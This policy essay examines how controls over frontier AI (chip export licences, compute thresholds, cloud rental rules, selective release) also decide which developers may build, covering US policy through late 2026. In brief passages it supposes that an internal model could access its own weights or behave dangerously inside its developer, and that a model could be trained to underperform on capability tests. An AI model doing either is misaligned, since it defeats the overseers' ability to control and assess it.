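# Coordinating Frontier AI Development: Safety Controls and the Question of Who May Build and Release

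## Why a safety control is also a control over who may build

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. Lawmakers identify such models by the computing power used to train them, their cost, or their performance in tests. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Many people, including some at those companies, want someone to have the power to stop a model that is too dangerous to train or release. Whoever can stop a developer's project also has a say in which developers can build.

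### From chips to release

Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that AI developers use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the large majority of the most advanced ones. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Cloud companies and a few of the largest developers install the chips in data centres by the thousand. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The word "compute" covers both the chips and the computing power they supply.

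To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of data through it and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then refines the model on narrower data and on human ratings of its answers, which takes far less compute. The developer also tests the model to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards work.

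Staff may use a model internally well before its release. Sastry and colleagues point out that harm can begin at this stage and may even be worse, since an internal model can more easily access private code, including its own weights. Release takes two main forms. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Publication is hard to undo. In 2023 researchers with $200 and one graphics chip removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had made public.

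Each stage from chip supply to release is a possible point of control, where someone can stop a developer from continuing. The legal form varies. A permit rule makes training or release unlawful until an official consents. An emergency stop order lets an official halt work that the developer needed no permission to begin. Either may apply only to developers or models above a measured threshold, such as a number of FLOP.

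### The race between developers

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the standard explanation of why outside control would be necessary even though no company wants its product to cause a disaster. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were describing a race they were part of. OpenAI endorsed their conclusion in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

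In most industries, buyers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would exceed anything the company could pay. Competition weakens these pressures further. If the biggest reward goes to whoever finishes first, a developer gains by moving money and time from safety to speed, and its rivals do the same to keep up. They then all finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier systems.

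A table for two developers shows the structure. The letters come from Askell and colleagues, and the numbers are only illustrative. Each pair lists Developer 1's payoff first.

| | Developer 2 takes care | Developer 2 cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 takes care** | a₁, a₂ (3, 3) | b₁, b₂ (0, 4) |
| **Developer 1 cuts corners** | c₁, c₂ (4, 0) | d₁, d₂ (1, 1) |

Suppose Developer 1 believes that its rival will take care with probability p. Taking care then has an expected value of p·a₁ + (1 − p)·b₁, and cutting corners has an expected value of p·c₁ + (1 − p)·d₁. With these numbers, taking care comes to 3p and cutting corners to 3p + 1, so cutting corners is better by one point whatever Developer 1 believes. The same is true for Developer 2. Both therefore cut corners and get 1, when both would prefer the 3 they would get if both took care, which makes this a collective-action problem.

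Askell and colleagues name five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual care (a), a smaller loss for a developer that takes care alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when both cut corners (d). With the payoffs in the table, more trust makes no difference, because p drops out of the comparison. But if a fine or lost business reduces the payoff from exploiting a careful rival from 4 to 2, Developer 1 does better by taking care whenever p is above one half. If the payoff from taking care alone also rises from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes competitive races, in which individual and collective interests diverge, from coordination problems, in which they mostly align. Changing the payoffs moves the developers some way from a race toward a coordination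 problem.

The paper acknowledges that its model is crude. It assumes that coming first is an advantage, though in many markets latecomers learn from the leader and overtake it. It also treats care as all or nothing and assumes that each side can see exactly what the other is doing. Finally, the game is played only once, whereas real developers meet repeatedly and can retaliate, which probably makes cooperation easier than the table suggests.

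Still, the pharmaceutical industry also rewards speed and has not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive there. This is the safety argument for giving an authority the power to stop projects. If it can halt a developer who cuts corners, it removes the payoff of 4 from the table, and a careful developer has less to fear from being careful.

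Close competition increases the pressure to rush, because a developer with a rival just behind it gains more from a little haste, while one with a long lead can more easily slow down. Taken alone, this argument implies that fewer developers should compete. People who find it persuasive have reason to notice that this would benefit the leading firm.

### Why compute is the handle

An authority also needs something it can control. Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen, five of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that compute is the best candidate for four reasons. It is detectable, since a large cluster fills a building and uses as much power as tens of thousands of homes. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or data set is easily copied. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and compare their speed, memory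 and bandwidth, which nobody can do with engineering talent. And its supply is concentrated in the few firms at the start of the chain. All of these properties have limits. A satellite can locate a data centre but cannot show what its machines are being used for, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

Most product regulation applies only once the product is on sale. For the gravest risks, Sastry and colleagues think that is too late. One copy of a finished model runs on little hardware, so nobody could reliably find every copy, especially stolen ones. A single use can also do disproportionate damage, for instance if a model helps someone design a pathogen and the design then circulates. They therefore want some control during development, before release. Refusing permission at that stage also has the greatest effect on who has a model at all.

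"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes three ways to use compute to govern AI. The first is visibility, meaning that a government knows who is training what. A US executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached by February 2024. The second is allocation, defined as the ability to influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". Examples include subsidised computing for universities and the export controls by which the United States has denied advanced chips to Chinese buyers. The third is enforcement. A cloud company could withhold large amounts of compute until a customer submits audit results, or a chip could stop working when its licence expires.

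Unusually for proponents of a control, Sastry and colleagues include "by whom" in the definition. They warn that governments could use compute controls to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule, and that powerful companies may try to use the state's new authority for their own ends. One mechanism they examine would let a large training run start only with the consent of several parties. They don't decide whether this would spread power, because no developer could do something reckless alone, or concentrate it by giving every holder of a veto enormous power over technical progress.

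Their five safeguards are these:

1. Leave small-scale computing and non-AI chips alone. By their estimate, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.
2. Use methods that protect privacy, such as technology that would tell a regulator whether a computation complied with the rules and nothing else about it.
3. Impose controls in advance only where the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
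4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
5. Write substantive and procedural limits into law: what regulators may ask for and from whom, public consultation on rules, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors and public reporting.

These measures are sensible, but some address the question of who may build more than others. The first protects universities, small firms and private individuals by exempting them from the system, but it does nothing for a company trying to reach the frontier, which the system covers. The second protects secrets. The third and fourth limit how often the power applies and keep it from becoming outdated. Only the fifth addresses the decision itself, by letting a court review it, but Sastry and colleagues do not say who should make the decision or how to divide it.

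The first safeguard may also weaken over time. Each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability, and each dollar buys more operations. A regulator who wants to keep control of that level of capability will have to regulate ever smaller computers, including those the safeguard was meant to leave alone. Sastry and colleagues expect compute controls to remain effective mainly for the newest and largest models, as long as increasing scale continues to improve capability.

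### A refusal selects winners

If an authority refuses a permit to one of three developers on grounds that any competent reviewer would accept, the two left in the market can take over its customers, its place in the queue for chips and, in time, its staff. A corrupt refusal would have the same effect, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a refusal was honest when the evidence is a trade secret or describes something dangerous.

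Delaying a model's approval holds its developer back, though less than refusing it would. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found in November 2024 that each of the four top-ranked developers had released or updated its best model within the previous three months. At that pace, an authority that approves two rival companies' models could still determine which company leads if one review takes six weeks and the other takes six months. The cost of compliance can also affect who leads, because a safety requirement that costs every developer the same amount is hardest on the one with the least money.

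Because a safety control can determine who may build AI, it attracts regulatory capture, in which regulated firms steer a regulator or rule toward their own interests and away from the public's. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists strategic lobbying among the ways an established firm can keep newcomers out. Opponents of controls have interests too. Meta gave away its first Llama model when it was behind the leaders, which according to Korinek and Vipra was the only way it could matter in the market. A rule against publishing weights would have prevented this. Each side's interests are a reason to check its arguments, but they don't settle whether those arguments are sound.

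### Few hands without a regime

It would be a mistake to conclude that the field is open to all comers as long as governments stay out. In their 2023 paper Vipra and Korinek explained why it might not be. Training a frontier model costs a great deal and running it costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of answers rises. Spread over a billion answers, a $100 million training run (GPT-4's reportedly cost more) adds ten cents to each; over a hundred billion, it adds a tenth of a cent. A newcomer with few customers cannot match that. They concluded that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly, a market that one producer can supply more cheaply than two, with lively competition only among weaker models. They even saw a possible benefit for safety, since a firm without close rivals has less reason to rush. (Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon all give money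 to the Brookings Institution, which published the paper; the two economists reported no company funding for it.)

Fourteen months later the same two economists described a market with "fierce competition". Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' comparisons of answers rather than a fixed test. Users would prefer the top model's answer to the second's only about 55% of the time. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. The tendency to monopoly was therefore not visible in what the models could do, which counts against defending a restrictive permit system on the ground that there is no competition left to harm.

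Competition among models did not extend to the chips they run on. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia held 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, and they note that the US Justice Department was reportedly concerned about how Nvidia allocated them. The compute used for frontier models had been growing about fourfold a year, and spending on it about threefold. In their reading, xAI's rise shows that the market is contestable for someone willing to spend the necessary sums, but few people can afford to. Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to push the market toward concentration later.

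Even without a regulatory regime, a chip supplier, a cloud company or a handful of investors can already decide whether a newcomer can build, and none of them has to publish reasons or hear an appeal. A state's refusal is more serious because a developer without a required permit has no lawful way forward in that country, whereas a developer turned away by one supplier can try another, if there is one.

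A good regime stops dangerous projects without giving any single party, whether a minister, an agency, a chip designer or the leading company, discretion over who else may build. Someone must have the power to stop a dangerous project, so a regime should be judged by how much discretion comes with that power. An official can stop a project but has very little freedom to choose among competitors if they must apply a published test to evidence that someone else gathered, and a court can overturn their decision.

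## Finding the points of control and who holds them

At the end of 2026 a US government bureau licenses exports of AI chips, Nvidia chooses its own customers, and developers decide who may use their new models. Anyone who wants to know who can stop whom has to go through the stages one at a time, from chip manufacture to the publication of weights, and ask five questions at each:

1. Who can refuse?
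2. On what stated grounds?
3. How fast do they decide?
4. What appeal is there?
5. Can the developer go elsewhere?

The same questions apply to proposed laws. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) describes a bill, the AI Overwatch Act, that would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China, adding a second party who can refuse a sale. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision in November 2026. According to a description relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new draft includes more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models. If that description is accurate, officials would learn more about training but gain no power to refuse it.

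### The United States at the end of 2026

Most of the government's power lies at the start of the chain, with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department. Its December 2024 controls cover chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, including some goods made abroad, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries, which make chips, and for the firms that package them. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and so fall under the licence rules, unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed two ways of showing this for chip designers based in, or with a parent company in, China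 and various other countries, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. These designers now generally need approved or authorised status.

An exporter whose application fails can appeal to the official who heads BIS. The Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind these rules, exempts them from the ordinary law under which courts review agency decisions.

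No federal law requires a permit to train a model, use it internally or release it, although the government issued an order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, an article in the AI Central newsletter, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute has tested frontier models more than 40 times, in many cases before the public could use them. The institute has no veto over the models it tests.

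| Point of control | Who can refuse | Stated grounds | Speed | Appeal | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | BIS; the foundry | National security, judged by the designer's location and parent; the foundry needs none | The rule applies until BIS approves the designer | Within BIS; none against the foundry | Very few other foundries |
| Chip sale | BIS, for exports; Nvidia, for any buyer | National security and foreign policy; Nvidia needs none | Over six months for the H200; Nvidia can refuse at once | Within BIS; none against Nvidia | AMD's or Huawei's chips, or rented compute |
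| Cloud rental | BIS, for large customers with Chinese parents; the cloud company, for anyone | National security; the company's own terms | Existing foreign data centres have 90 days to get a licence | Within BIS; contract law | Another cloud company, or a smaller amount |
| Training | The developer | Its own policy | At once | None | No outside refusal to avoid |
| Internal use | The developer | Its own policy | At once | None | No outside refusal to avoid |
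| Selective release | The developer | Security, as the developer judges it | At once | None for a customer left out | A rival's model, if one is as good |
| General release | The developer; exceptionally, the government | The developer's policy; no licensing test in law | At once for the developer | None for customers | A rival's model |
| Publication of weights | The developer, until it publishes | Its own policy | Only beforehand | None | Anyone with a copy can share it |

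### Public control through chip licences

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that the rule governed who could import chips, where buyers could install them, how they had to secure them and how they could share AI capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the rule by citing the danger that advanced models will help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also cites the statute's view that national security depends on American leadership in technology. An official could therefore cite the same document to refuse a chip export on grounds of either safety or competition.

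The rule sorted countries into three tiers, as Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains. The United States and 18 allies had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo had almost none. All other countries, including Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union, had a quota. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts it at roughly 50,000 H100 chips per country for the three years to 2027. Data centre operators in this middle tier could apply for more chips under separate caps. BIS set those caps to keep their clusters about twelve months behind the size it expected frontier training to need, so even a very careful developer in one of these countries could not buy enough chips to reach the frontier. American companies with a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep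 at least half of their AI computing power at home.

The rule also required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, including models trained abroad on controlled chips. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one.

None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, an under secretary in the Trump administration told enforcement staff to ignore the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cites the burden on companies and the offence to dozens of countries "downgraded" to the second tier. BIS did not dispute the dangers it had described four months earlier. It repealed the text only in November 2026, so one official's instruction kept a worldwide licensing system unenforced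 for eighteen months while it was still law. During that time, companies were unsure which older controls survived. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. It argued that these chips are generations behind the latest ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, without prior public comment, as the statute permits.

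Some of the conditions concern security. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Others protect American customers. Exports may not delay their orders, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of its US shipments. The government also takes 25% of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. This gives the licensing authority a financial reason to approve exports that it is supposed to review for security risks.

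By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to ship. Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got all the chips they sought, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000. Over 30% of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military links, though only Tencent, with 150,000 chips, was on the list when BIS approved its purchase. The Pentagon listed Baidu, BYD and Alibaba in February, withdrew the listing, and restored it in June. Commerce says it followed the January rule. That may well be true, but the rule doesn't explain why Alibaba got 8% of its request and Tencent got all of it.

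The US government, Beijing and Nvidia could each block chip sales to China, and each did at some point. Nvidia's spokesman told the *New York Times* that the US reviews took more than six months, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few had, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Beijing also had to allow the purchases. Once it did, Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then stopped all shipments, including those with licences.

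**Renting instead of buying.** A Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent time on them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links demand for rented chips to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips. Under the interim rule of 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to supply a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies with parents in China or another embargoed country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that the rule also covers a middleman who uses the chips to train a model for such a company.

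The threshold is low, at about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. Running at 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would need about two years to repeat GPT-4's training run. The Diffusion Rule let a company in the middle tier import more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The stated reason is the risk that chips will be diverted, but a local data centre operator in Malaysia must wait for a licence while an American competitor there need not.

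It is also unclear whether BIS has the authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give itself power over remote access, but Congress never passed it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already barred much of this business, and invites companies that broke them to report themselves. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it, so it is hard to say who decides, even though the rule is in BIS's name.

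The sharpest dispute over who influenced export-control decisions concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer that officials suspected of passing chips to China. Megaspeed denies it. According to a joint government account in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce opened the case in 2024 and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel asked investigators for information and wrote that Kessler had authorised him to contact them. The investigators declined to meet him, and the Justice Department later took over the case. Despite its title, NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* cautions that the sequence does not establish favourable treatment. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, seventeen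 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four unnamed people go further, claiming that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler held up dozens of investigations, in many cases after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Lutnick's spokesman calls any allegation of interference "completely false". The claims are serious but unproven, and neither a refused buyer nor a rival chipmaker has a procedure for testing them.

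Congress can check BIS's licensing decisions to a limited extent. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the 2018 Act gives certain committees access to licensing information and lets the House Foreign Affairs Committee publish it if secrecy would harm the national interest. The H200 figures became public this way in November 2026, six months after the last approval they cover. But lawmakers used this power to ask why BIS had approved so much, and it offers little to a company that BIS has wrongly refused.

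### Private control through selective release

Anthropic describes its model Mythos Preview as far more capable than any publicly available system. The company restricted access to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium it set up to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central reports that members also share sensitive technical information and best practices. Because both the model and the consortium are Anthropic's, it could choose which companies to admit without an official's consent and had no obligation to give a hearing to those it left out.

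Security is a good reason to release such a model selectively. A model that finds flaws for the people who maintain a power grid's software can find the same flaws for attackers. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start work before the maintainers have repaired anything. Restricting the first release gives defenders a temporary head start. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when the restriction is short and the members have software to repair.

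Members also gain early use of a model their competitors cannot buy, a benefit unrelated to repairs. In April 2026 the competition-policy publication ProMarket argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. According to AI Central's summary, ProMarket added that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

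The legal argument depends on what the members agreed among themselves. Section 1 would not normally apply to a company that chooses its own customers, because it has not made an agreement with a competitor, but it could apply to a joint understanding to keep others out. Courts ask whether a collaboration stays reasonably tied to its legitimate purpose and whether the companies setting its terms arranged them to their own advantage. Neither question requires proof that the security reason is false. This seems the right approach for a designer too, because a group can respond to a real danger and still exclude more companies than the danger requires. A designer could check whether a direct rival of Anthropic's that maintains critical software could join on the same terms as a customer. A published admission test and an end date would let outsiders check this too.

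### Early control is firm, late control is precise

BIS can police chip sales because chips are physical and few companies make them. But a licensing officer cannot tell from a shipment of H200s whether the chips will train a dangerous model, a harmless one or none at all. BIS had to write an exception into its November rule for systems that only recommend products and content, because a limit on computing power would otherwise have covered online shops. Such a limit can also miss dangerous models. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that AlphaFold 2 surpassed humans at predicting how proteins fold with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. A specialised model of that size could be dangerous in another field, and a limit low enough to catch it would also catch many harmless projects.

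At release, evaluators can test the model itself, and its developer can give access to a hospital's security team but not to an anonymous account. But by then the developer has spent the money and wants a return, staff may have been using the model for months, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Blocking release keeps the public from using the model, which helps a good deal if the danger is misuse by customers but much less if the danger is theft or the model's own behaviour inside the company.

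Cloud rental falls between the two. A cloud company knows who is paying and can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, which a chip seller cannot do. The cloud company sees little of the work itself, mainly how many chips the customer is using, when, and how much internet traffic they generate. Heim and colleagues note that this information is often sufficient to tell training from everyday use, since a model that serves customers needs constant traffic, but it does not reveal what the model will be able to do.

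## Deciding which developers and models are covered

Wherever an authority applies its control, it has to say which developers are covered. Lawmakers can count the operations used in training, look at a company's revenue or research spending, test what a model can do, or leave the decision to an official. Most rules combine two or more of these. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes prepared at the governor's request, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to provide a way to change both the metric and the cutoff.

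### Where lawmakers have drawn the line

The 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act each started with the number of computing operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, uses a compute threshold and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a lower compute threshold than California's but would cover only companies with a lot of money, including Anthropic. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, divides large developers into two tiers.

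| Rule | Training compute | Money | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) | Over 10²⁶ operations; over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Commerce Secretary, up or down |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | None | European Commission, up or down |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties | The state legislature |
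| Anthropic's framework (a proposal) | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | An agency would review the criteria at least yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Over 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Over three years: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; for the top tier, $5 billion and $10 billion | A Commerce under secretary, upward only |

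New York and Illinois now also have frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the state definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

A developer can meet the financial test in Anthropic's framework through either revenue or spending, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires both. The framework would therefore cover an investor-funded laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has no revenue, but the laboratory would fall outside both of the Act's tiers, however large its models were. The Act also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a careful developer reaches the spending threshold slightly sooner.

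Choosing which revenue to count is difficult. California and the FRONTIER Act use gross revenue and include affiliates. An auditor can check that figure, and a company can't easily avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But a large retailer that trained one big model would count as a large developer in California. Anthropic's test uses revenue derived from AI, which fits the purpose better, but a company like Google would have to work out how much of its advertising income comes from AI.

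A financial test covers the companies best able to pay for compliance, but it misses small companies with dangerous models. How serious that gap is depends on how much such models cost to train.

### What 10²⁶ operations buys

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run as six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

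For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP

An H100 chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the training run takes about 73 million chip-hours, or five months on 20,000 chips. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the run costs $131 million.

That price comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which calls it rather optimistic. The paper estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs only $70 million, which implies chips working nearly twice as fast as assumed here. Both estimates leave out staff, experiments and everything after the main run. Even so, a company could cross the 10²⁶ threshold without coming near $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Crossing 10²⁵ costs about a tenth as much.

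These costs also fall over time. Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third of the previous year's level each year, and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite for machine-learning chips.

| Years later | FLOP for the same capability | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | $131 million |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | $31 million |
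| 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $7.5 million |
| 3 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million |

The example model is only 5% above the 10²⁶ threshold, so at this pace, after a little over two weeks, a developer could match its capability while staying below that threshold. For a model at three times the threshold, this would take a year. Within about 26 months, a developer could match the example model while staying below the European threshold too, for the price of a large house in some cities.

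Lowering the compute threshold to keep up would bring in start-ups and university groups. But as Heim and Koessler point out, raising it to exempt them would give up oversight of models that may be as dangerous as before. Cheaper chips let more people afford a training run of a given size, but they don't change what that run can produce. Heim and Koessler therefore think it may be a mistake for the EU AI Act to list hardware efficiency among the reasons for changing the threshold.

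### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose.

Supporters of compute thresholds argue that a developer plans its compute before training, so a regulator can learn the figure in advance, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model's design. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, whereas one facing a capability test can train its model to do badly on the test and keep the capability. So they would use compute only to select models for notification and testing, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards a developer needs.

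This argument works best when the burden of being covered is light. If coverage requires only a report and some tests, a developer wrongly included loses some time and money. Under a permit rule, the same mistake stops its work until an official approves it. Heim and Koessler accept that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Sara Hooker ran the research laboratory of Cohere, a commercial model developer, which turned her essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. She points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ rather than some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models also keep improving. On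 one public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years.

Some of her evidence concerns size rather than compute. She notes that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. But by the formula above, the smaller model would have used as much compute if its developers had trained it on 22 times as many tokens. Her comparison of Llama 3 8B with Falcon 180B is stronger evidence. She reports that Llama easily beats Falcon, which took about five times as much compute (180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, against 8 billion and 15 trillion).

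Her objections about measurement are harder to answer. When one company publishes a model and another continues training it, the operations have to be added up across both companies. Many products pass a request through several models, and the rules she examined did not specify whether to count them together. The 2023 order applied its lower limit to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. One biological model exceeded that limit sixfold but showed no clear sign of being more dangerous than its predecessors.

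Hooker would prefer a threshold that adjusts automatically to a fixed percentile of each year's models, together with an index of several performance measures. The percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would cover the same share of models each year regardless of how dangerous they were.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for. Both sides agree that compute should not determine which safeguards a model needs, but they disagree about how many dangerous models would fall below a compute threshold used as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* sides with Heim and Koessler, arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That pattern is a good reason to expect a new danger to appear first in models above the threshold,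 but it is weak evidence about later models that reproduce the same capabilities with less compute.

### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, a few months after both works came out. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developer trains it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that reach a correct result.

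Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, because later training usually added about 1% more compute and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. That advice is now outdated, since xAI described reinforcement learning at the scale of the main run when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. If each stage takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a model uses 1.4 × 10²⁶ in total but falls below a 10²⁶ threshold when only the main run counts. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by including later training. A recital in the EU AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

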